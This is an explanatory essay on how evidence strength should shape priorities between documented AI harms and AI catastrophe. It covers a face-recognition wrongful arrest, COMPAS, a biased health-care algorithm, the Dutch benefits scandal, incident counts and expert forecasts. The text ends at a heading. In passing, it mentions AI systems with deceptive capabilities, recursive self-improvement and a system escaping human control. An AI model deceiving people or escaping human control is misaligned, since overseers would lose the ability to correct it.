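# How the strength of evidence should affect priorities between present AI harms and AI catastrophe

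## The gap in evidence and the choice it creates

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) have already happened, and police, courts and newspapers have records of them. Other dangers, up to human extinction, have not happened, and the case for guarding against them rests on argument, indirect tests of AI systems and expert judgement. Charities, regulators and legislatures have to divide limited money, attention and lawmaking between the two, and their advisers disagree about how much the difference in evidence should matter.

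A *documented harm* is an injury from AI already in use, supported by records, measurements or findings. A *catastrophe* is an event that kills at least a million people or does comparable damage. Extinction is the most extreme case, and most estimates of catastrophe are not estimates of extinction.

### An arrest and a forecast

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had put the photograph from a suspect's fake identity card through face recognition software, which searches a large store of faces for likely matches, and it returned Lipps. She spent more than five months in custody. At a press conference in March 2026, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his department had made mistakes and said his detectives had wrongly assumed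 West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

So the responsible official's public admission and the dates of Lipps's detention support this case. Other parts still rest on her account alone. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. According to her complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), North Dakota dropped the charges and released her on Christmas Eve after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then, she had lost her home and her car.

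The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are subjective probabilities, which express how likely the experts judge such a disaster to be. The experts argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and some doubted that the toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would prompt protective laws first. Outsiders can examine this reasoning, but they can't check the estimates against past frequency because no such disaster has ever happened.

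The number also depends heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. The same panel's median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democratic norms. Their 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance of that much harm within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would qualify, so the 21.5% and the 5% are estimates for different kinds of event. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

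### Four claims that need separate evidence

Someone who cites a case like Lipps's in an argument about priorities is usually claiming that the harm is real, that people know its size, that AI caused it, and that a remedy works. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The harm here is real. That was the easy question, though even it took a while to settle. In March, Zibolski still declined to apologise to Lipps herself because the investigation was open.

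Its size is much less clear. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, and FindLaw, a legal information site, reports at least a dozen in the United States. These are minimum counts, because they include a case only after someone notices the software's role and a lawyer or reporter takes it up. They also don't show how many searches the police ran.

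AI was a cause of Lipps's arrest, since Fargo police would probably never have heard of her without the software, but it does not follow that AI caused all five months of her detention. Zibolski pointed out that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person who carries it. If that is what happened, the software may have matched the photograph correctly, and the detectives made the mistake by assuming it showed the thief. FindLaw notes that a prosecutor's office then sought the warrant and a judge approved it. FindLaw attributes the long wait in a Tennessee jail to Lipps's fight against extradition, while her complaint attributes it to alleged probation violations from an unrelated earlier matter.

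The claim that a remedy works has the least support. *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (Prairie Public, 2026) describes a temporary directive in Fargo. Only criminal investigators may use the technology, a commander must approve each case beforehand and track every submission, and searches must go through state or federal bodies, never through another department's system. The department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adds a monthly review of uses and case outcomes, which could in time show whether wrongful arrests become rarer. A Kentucky case gives some reason to wait for that result. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers the suit of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud in 2024 and who later showed that he had not been at the bank. According to Osorio's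 complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that a match is only a lead and cannot establish identity. If the complaint is right, an innocent man was jailed despite a sensible rule.

The evidence for the same four claims is different for catastrophe. Nobody can show that the harm is real in the way Lipps's is, only that the danger is real. The forecasting question stipulates the size of the harm and also its cause, since it covers disasters that AI directly causes. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the probability and the remedy. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe are candid about the lack of a remedy. Evan Hubinger, the science lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by TheWrap that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and superintelligence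 means AI far more capable than people. Saeri and colleagues' findings are a little more hopeful. Their experts put 18 of 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe without practical safeguards, but only five with them. That difference is itself a matter of expert judgement, however, and nobody has measured how much the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe.

### Three positions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Guests who disagreed about existential risk, the risk of extinction or something close to it, differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree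 about how fast it will advance and whether society can recover from failures. The guests of one technology podcast are a narrow sample, however, and may understate how much disagreement over priorities is moral.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for work on the industry's harms, thinks documented harms should come first. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru calls claims of existential risk overblown and argues that company leaders promote their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, which helps them escape liability under existing law. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi argues for the same priority on grounds of evidence and tractability (how much of a problem a further unit of effort removes). People can already study the victims and mechanisms of job losses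 and biased outputs, so there is something concrete to work on, whereas El Louadi rates the tractability of a misaligned superintelligence as near zero.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, adds an argument from fairness in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that the people AI systems harm today are disproportionately poor or marginalised, and that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. Better forecasts will not refute this argument, because it does not depend on any forecast.

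El Louadi's argument is easier to challenge. He rates the concentration of power in a few firms as having good evidence but low tractability, so even in his own table the two don't always go together. He also relied on the fact that, as of November 2025, nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with ever less human help. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that this process was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that AI systems now improve parts of their own machinery but denies that this comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration.

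**Catastrophe first.** In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced by Klainerman, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The view reached far more people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm as millions of people learned that researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Hubinger backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible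 loss of control very soon. A former optimist's change of mind probably deserves more weight than another statement from a lifelong pessimist, but it is still a judgement.

The best short argument for this position is Yampolskiy's, recorded by Koçak and colleagues, that existential risk allows no second chance. A city that jails the wrong woman can release her, compensate her and change its rules. Most safety practice depends on learning from accidents in this way, which is impossible after an accident that leaves nobody able to learn. Firm evidence may therefore arrive only with the catastrophe itself, a problem policy writers call the "evidence dilemma". The stakes are also so large that slightly reducing the chance of catastrophe could outweigh a great deal of present good. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that Coxon never explained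 what anyone should do, and however large a danger is, funders can't reduce it if there is nothing useful to fund.

One option is to fund measures that are worthwhile under either view, which lets people act without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan lean this way in a November 2026 essay, where they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Computer security for hospitals, banks and power grids is an example. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 (by no means all of it involving AI), and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a first major AI disaster. But such measures don't address every harm. Better-defended power grids would not have helped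 Lipps and might do little against a system that had already escaped human control. Funders would still have to divide the rest of their money between present harms and catastrophe.

### Risk, ambiguity and expected value

Decision theorists distinguish between several conditions that people usually just call uncertainty. Under *risk*, the probability is known. If a bag holds 50 red marbles and 50 black ones, the chance of drawing red is one half. Car insurance comes close to this, because insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers. The set of past cases used to estimate a probability is called a *reference class*.

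Under *ambiguity*, nobody knows which probability is right. The bag still holds 100 red and black marbles, but a stranger filled it and did not reveal the mix. A draw will still be either red or black, but the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 100%.

*Deep uncertainty* goes further, in that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. Parents who ask what work a five-year-old should prepare for face deep uncertainty, since some of the jobs of 2050 do not exist yet and no two advisers would list the same ones. Someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe lies roughly within the experts' range faces ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable reference class exists, which puts their view closer to deep uncertainty.

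*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a market trader takes $300 on a dry day and $100 on a wet one, and the chance of rain is 25%. The expected takings are 0.75 × $300 + 0.25 × $100 = $250 a day, which is the average over a long run of days. If the trader moves to an unfamiliar town and knows only that the chance of rain is between 0 and 50%, the expected takings are between $300 and $200. Because the probability is ambiguous, the expected value is a range, and the trader cannot tell from the calculation alone which figure in it to act on.

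### An invented fund with two programmes

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a fund has $100 million and is considering two programmes. Each figure below assumes that one programme receives the whole sum.

Programme A works against a documented harm. It saves between 80 and 120 lives, with a best estimate of 100.

Programme C works against a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. It cuts the chance of that catastrophe by one part in a thousand of whatever the chance is. The fund's advisers put the chance anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, with a best estimate of 1%. The expected number of lives saved is therefore

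chance of catastrophe × 1/1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 × chance of catastrophe.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A: lives saved | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Chance of the catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |
| Programme C: expected lives saved | 1 | 100 | 500 |

Programmes A and C are deliberately tied at a best estimate of 100, or $1 million per life, so a preference for either has to come from something else, such as the width of the range or a rule for handling it. Programme A's high estimate is 1.5 times its low one, while Programme C's is 500 times its low one. All of the spread in C's estimates comes from uncertainty about the chance of the catastrophe.

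The two estimates of 100 lives saved also describe different things. If the fund chooses A, it saves about 100 people. If it chooses C, and the chance of catastrophe really is 1%, the money lowers that chance to 0.999%. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000, the spending makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and in the remaining case it saves 10 million people.

The example leaves out future generations because counting them would break the tie through a moral premise before considering the evidence. Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, would object to this omission for any catastrophe that might end humanity, because such a catastrophe would also prevent all later lives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces how this reasoning depends on the arguments for AI as a leading existential risk, so doubts about those arguments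 also affect the ranking of immediate and distant harms.

Fixing Programme C's effect at one part in a thousand is also a generous assumption, because for a real programme that figure might be harder to establish than the chance of the catastrophe. If the true effect were one part in ten thousand, C would save 10 lives at the best estimate, and A would save 100.

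## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

The range for Programme A, 80 to 120 lives, assumes that the fund knows roughly the size of the harm. For real AI harms, people most often quote a count of incidents. A count can show that a kind of harm happens, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm there is, because each case must get past several people to be counted, and any of them can stop it or let through a case that doesn't belong.

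### How a harm enters a count

A harm can be counted only if someone notices it. Angela Lipps knew she had been arrested, but a person whom software wrongly rejects for a job has no easy way to tell that the software made a mistake.

Before a harm is counted as an AI incident, someone has to attribute it to AI. The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors log cases from documents such as news stories and court papers. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell those editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Some counts use a looser test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks AI stories in the news. The monitor lists Qantas's plan to cut 850 office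 jobs as an AI incident, although the airline is moving that work to a contractor in India and AI is only part of the reason.

An incident is counted only if someone reports it, and the law affects how many are reported. In an example unrelated to AI, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Congress established to field tips about child abuse, received 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory.

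Finally, an editor, an agency or a computer program decides whether to count the report, and as how many incidents. The AI Incident Database counts one incident for the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. It also counts one for a couple in Florida whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy, and one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

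Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people suffer a harm in a year. A fifth of them notice it, half of those blame AI, half of those report it, and editors accept 80% of the reports. The count is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. If publicity doubles the share who notice, the count rises to 80, and if nobody can notice, it falls to zero, although 1,000 people are harmed in each case.

### Three counts compared

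The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. Its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). These are allegations, and the editors don't rule on whether each one is true. They leave out routine outages and errors that never get beyond testing. They also exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios, so the contrast between the archive's 1,600 or so present harms and its lack of catastrophes reflects only its rules for inclusion.

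The OECD's total is far larger, at about 18,935 in November 2026, but it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One is a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and another is a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models do the sorting, and that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event. The same page gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The models also make mistakes. They filed a story about a police warning in Hyderabad as a hazard, on the ground that no harm had occurred, although the monitor's own summary describes significant financial fraud by hackers using AI.

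US companies must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million reports for the year, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | CyberTipline, AI-related reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cases come from | Public documents that editors review | News articles that language models sort | Companies and the public |
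| What counts as one | An event, however many people it harms | An event or a possible future harm in the news | A report, even about an image that others have already reported |
| Latest total | Numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) | About 18,935 (November 2026) | 1.5 million (2025) |
| Missing denominator | How much people use AI | How much people use AI | How many people use generative AI, and how many files companies screen |

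Nobody can add these totals together or rank them. None of them could support a range as narrow as Programme A's, so a fund that wanted a range that narrow would need studies that estimate an effect in a known population.

### More use, more coverage or more harm

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Yearly totals stayed below 100 until 2022. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the rising count as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

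The count of AI incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use doubled over that time, incidents per use fell by about 22%, but if use grew by only a fifth, incidents per use rose by about 29%. The count alone can't show which happened. Air safety can be measured better, in deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970 according to the AI Incident Database. AI in general has no equivalent of the passenger mile, since a chatbot's answer and a police face search are hardly the same unit.

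The obvious way to measure self-driving car crashes is per mile driven, but the official US figures don't allow this. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain companies to report a crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, if an automated system was on within 30 seconds of it. They don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company that reports more crashes may drive more miles, or have cars that transmit better data. In June 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles, so any fall in reports after that date partly reflects the new rule.

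It is harder to tell how much of the rise in recorded incidents comes from press coverage. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The added attention is some reason to suspect that coverage explains part of the rise. The falling share is poor evidence of safety, though, because more stories on other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices, would lower it without reducing harm.

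Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to look into. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents in the three months covered by the *AI Incident Roundup* that Atherton published in February 2026, and 148 between May and July. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of faked election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

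Some of the growth is surely real, though the totals can't show how much. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in that batch, with 27 entries, and criminals could not clone a daughter's voice for an extortion call until the tools were cheap and good enough.

### Two headline figures

In January 2026, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* reported that AI-related reports to NCMEC had risen at least fifteen-fold in 2025 and that the vast majority came from Amazon. MediaPost described the reports from the first half of that year as concerning "AI-generated" abuse material, but that description was wrong for most of the year's reports. Amazon had been scanning images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and it reported whatever its software flagged. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training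 data*, the company said that it set up this reporting channel in 2024 and warned NCMEC then that the reports would lack the detail investigators need.

After people at Amazon reviewed the files, the company confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports from the training data and withdrew the other 1,093,671 as false positives, an error rate of 99.6%. Amazon conducted the review itself and has an interest in a low number of confirmed reports. But even before the review, the reports measured one firm's screening and provided little evidence of what offenders were doing with AI.

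NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* makes it possible to redo the comparison without Amazon's reports. AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, roughly 22 times as many. Removing Amazon's 1.1 million leaves between 330,000 and 400,000, depending on rounding, which is five or six times the 2024 total. This comparison is still rough because the 2024 total may include some of Amazon's reports. The headline increase was badly inflated, but the underlying problem is serious. More than 182,000 of the remaining reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims.

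The second figure concerns water. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed by the entire population" of the town, a line that Undark (2025) quotes. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned it. When Hao (2025) investigated, she found that a government document had labelled the town's water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. The corrected sum is

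5,329,584,000 litres a year for the data centre ÷ 5,097,946,720 litres for the residents = 1.045.

Dividing the mislabelled figure by the town's population would have exposed the error. It gives each of the 88,000 residents about 58 litres a year, which is less than a glass a day for drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure is about 159 litres a day per resident.

After the correction, Hao's and Masley's figures still differ almost fivefold. Hao's 1.045 assumes the data centre draws the most water the company would be permitted to use, whereas Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts its use at about 0.22 times the town's. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how far to discount it, and because companies sometimes ask for a larger allowance later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her new wording, that the data centre "could use" more than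 the residents, is fair as an upper limit but would be a poor forecast. The unit error was a plain mistake, but the remaining gap comes from a choice about what to measure.

### Harms that nobody reports

Leaving harms out of a count is at least as common an error as overstating them, and it is harder to catch because readers don't report missing numbers. The corrections above are therefore not a reason to discount every figure about present harms.

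Applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly marks down may never find out, because they get an ordinary rejection and can't see their scores or compare them with anyone else's. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a similar allegation, that hiring tools from the company Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants for employers. Secret scores aren't necessarily wrong, but applicants can't challenge scores they don't know about. The entry counts as one incident, however many applicants the tools scored.

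Researchers with access to thousands of decisions might find that a tool rejects one group unfairly often, even when no individual could prove unfair treatment. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, however, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events enters the database as an "issue" rather than an incident. The most informative kind of evidence about hidden scoring may therefore leave the incident count unchanged. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader point that intangible harm, which includes bias and violations of rights, is harder to detect than tangible harm.

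A harm can also result from a system's failure to act. One entry concerns the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the shaking and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. People who receive no warning have no way of knowing that they should have received one.

Even visible harms can take years to enter the database. Maryland police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly based on a face recognition lead, but the case wasn't added until 2026. In the meantime, the total for 2021 was too low. Stanford HAI adds that the database favors English-language media and prominent cases, so the Kosovo entries may be less a distortion than an indication of what editors miss elsewhere.

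Official channels have the same gaps. NHTSA warns that makers of cars with driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, and that the owner may not mention that the system was on. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that sent them in had flagged only about 11,000. The CyberTipline's AI figures were therefore too low in this respect, though they were far too high in another over much of the same period.

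No single multiplier can correct incident counts for underreporting, because the share of incidents that gets reported differs between types of harm and changes over time. A robotaxi that floats into a waterway will probably make the news, whereas a wrong score in a hiring system probably won't. A funder who ranked present harms by their counts would therefore favour crashes and scams over less visible mistakes in hiring or benefits, whatever the true numbers were. A law that made employers disclose their scoring tools might sharply raise the count of hiring incidents even as the harm itself fell.

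### Checks for any count

- Find out what counts as one: a person, an event, a news story or a report.
- See whether a single source supplied most of the total or most of the increase.
- Look for changes in the law, the reporting threshold or the editors' methods between the dates compared.
- Ask what the count should be divided by, and whether anyone has that number.
- Check whether people reviewed the raw reports, and how many survived.
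- Convert a large total into an amount per person per day and see whether it is believable.
- Ask whether the victims would know that AI had harmed them. If they wouldn't, a low count is no reassurance.

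## How well studies of present AI harm hold up

A study that follows a known group of people can show how common a harm is, whereas incident counts don't include the number of people exposed. Three of the five bodies of evidence below rest on such studies, the fourth on official inquiries, and the fifth mostly on lawsuits. The same questions apply to all five: what was measured, what was it compared with, how large was the effect, has anyone repeated the finding, and does it hold for systems now in use?

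### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

COMPAS is a commercial score, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court records, and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

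| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of those rated higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of those not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |

The bottom row has the figures behind ProPublica's case. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had a low rating, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

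Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both races, and ProPublica agreed that about 60% of such ratings were correct in each group. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel analysed the same data separately and found no predictive bias by race. The two sides had taken the same 805 Black defendants, who were rated higher-risk but had no new arrest, and divided them by different totals. ProPublica used the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe used the 2,174 with a higher-risk rating.

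A score is *calibrated* if each value of it means the same chance of reoffending in every group. Northpointe relied on a close relative, predictive parity, which asks this only of the people above a cutoff. ProPublica wanted equal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one identity:

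false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), v is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, and m is the share of reoffenders with a low rating. Suppose v is 60% and m is 35% for both races. At the Black base rate of 51%, the false positive rate is 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45%. At the white base rate of 39%, it is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 28%. No adjustment to the score can remove that difference while v and m are the same for both races. So both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which kind of error matters more, which is a moral question that more data won't settle.

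Other researchers have reanalyzed the data many times since. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake. Among people assessed too late for a full two-year follow-up, ProPublica had dropped those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, so the racial gap of 45% to 23% remains. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved right falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white ones, which makes the score look worse than either side had thought.

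Whether race itself raises scores is less settled. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, past crimes and some other factors. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to reconstruct the secret formula, disputes this, suggesting that age affects the score in a way ProPublica's adjustment missed, in which case race need not affect it at all. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to the same data and concluded that race does raise scores, and that common prediction models make the bias in the data worse. The second conclusion is shakier as a claim about COMPAS, because they describe ProPublica's file as the data that trained COMPAS, whereas Barenstein points out that the developer's data and model are secret.

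Their objection to the base rates is stronger. The 51% and 39% are arrest rates, and nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests partly reflects that difference in policing.

Most of this work reuses one county's records from 2013 and 2014, and *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) warns that the results may not carry over to places with other practices. The score's modest accuracy seems to carry over. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), COMPAS ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 68% of the time, in line with reports from many other jurisdictions. The racial gap in errors could still differ elsewhere, which matters because COMPAS is still widely used, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai.

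A false positive also has to influence a judge's decision before it causes harm, and Barenstein notes that it isn't clear how far judges rely on the score when they set bail. The data give a good estimate of how often the score was wrong, but not of how many extra nights anyone spent in jail.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The Broward data use arrests as a proxy for crime because researchers can't observe crime directly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a similar case where they could observe both the proxy and what it stood for.

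Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find those patients. The algorithm in the study predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and treated high cost as a sign of high need. The researchers had scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

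The bias arose because the algorithm predicted cost rather than need. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients because they received less care, so accurate forecasts of cost understated their need. Checking the predictions only against later costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because on cost the algorithm passed the test that Northpointe had proposed for COMPAS. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

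According to the paper's abstract, removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The actual change for patients would probably have been smaller. Those figures come from a simulation of the group that the software put forward automatically, in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Doctors had a say in who actually joined, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. When Obermeyer and colleagues filled the same number of places with the patients whose predicted health was worst, the share was 29.2%. That gap of ten percentage points is still large, and doctors had done very little to narrow it, since random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black.

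This is the best-replicated of the five findings. The manufacturer, which had good reason to look for a flaw in the finding, ran the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers then had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because changing the suspected cause, what the algorithm predicted, removed most of the excess.

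Even so, nobody measured how much sicker people became, or whether any died, from not getting a place. The paper cites an industry estimate that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, but that figure doesn't show how many were harmed. Predicting cost was standard across the industry in 2019. More recently, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for detecting this kind of distortion using the records of only 1,024 patients. Checking today's tools could therefore require relatively few records, but the study did not survey the tools that hospitals now use.

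### The Dutch benefits scandal

Of the cases discussed here, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal has by far the strongest evidence that harm occurred. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their benefits. Many fell deep into debt. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

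Campaigners often cite the scandal as a harm from AI, and a self-learning model did play a part. From 2013 it gave benefit applications a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focused on the model.

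The AI model helped determine which parents were harmed, but the severity of the harm came from the law and the officials. Officials read the law as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. Under that reading, a parent who received €10,000 in a year and could not prove a €500 payment towards the cost of care owed back the full €10,000. Without the model, officials would have picked other parents for checks, perhaps with fewer foreigners among them, and ruined those who had made small mistakes. With the model but a proportionate rule, the parent in this example would have owed about €500.

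Some families were harmed without the model ever flagging them. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used, and harsh recoveries had begun years before the model existed. Working out the model's share of the damage would require a count of the parents whom only the model singled out, and neither official report gives one. The authority has since stopped using the model, and the scandal is better evidence of what happens when officials punish people severely on suspicion than of the error rate of any current system.

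### Young workers

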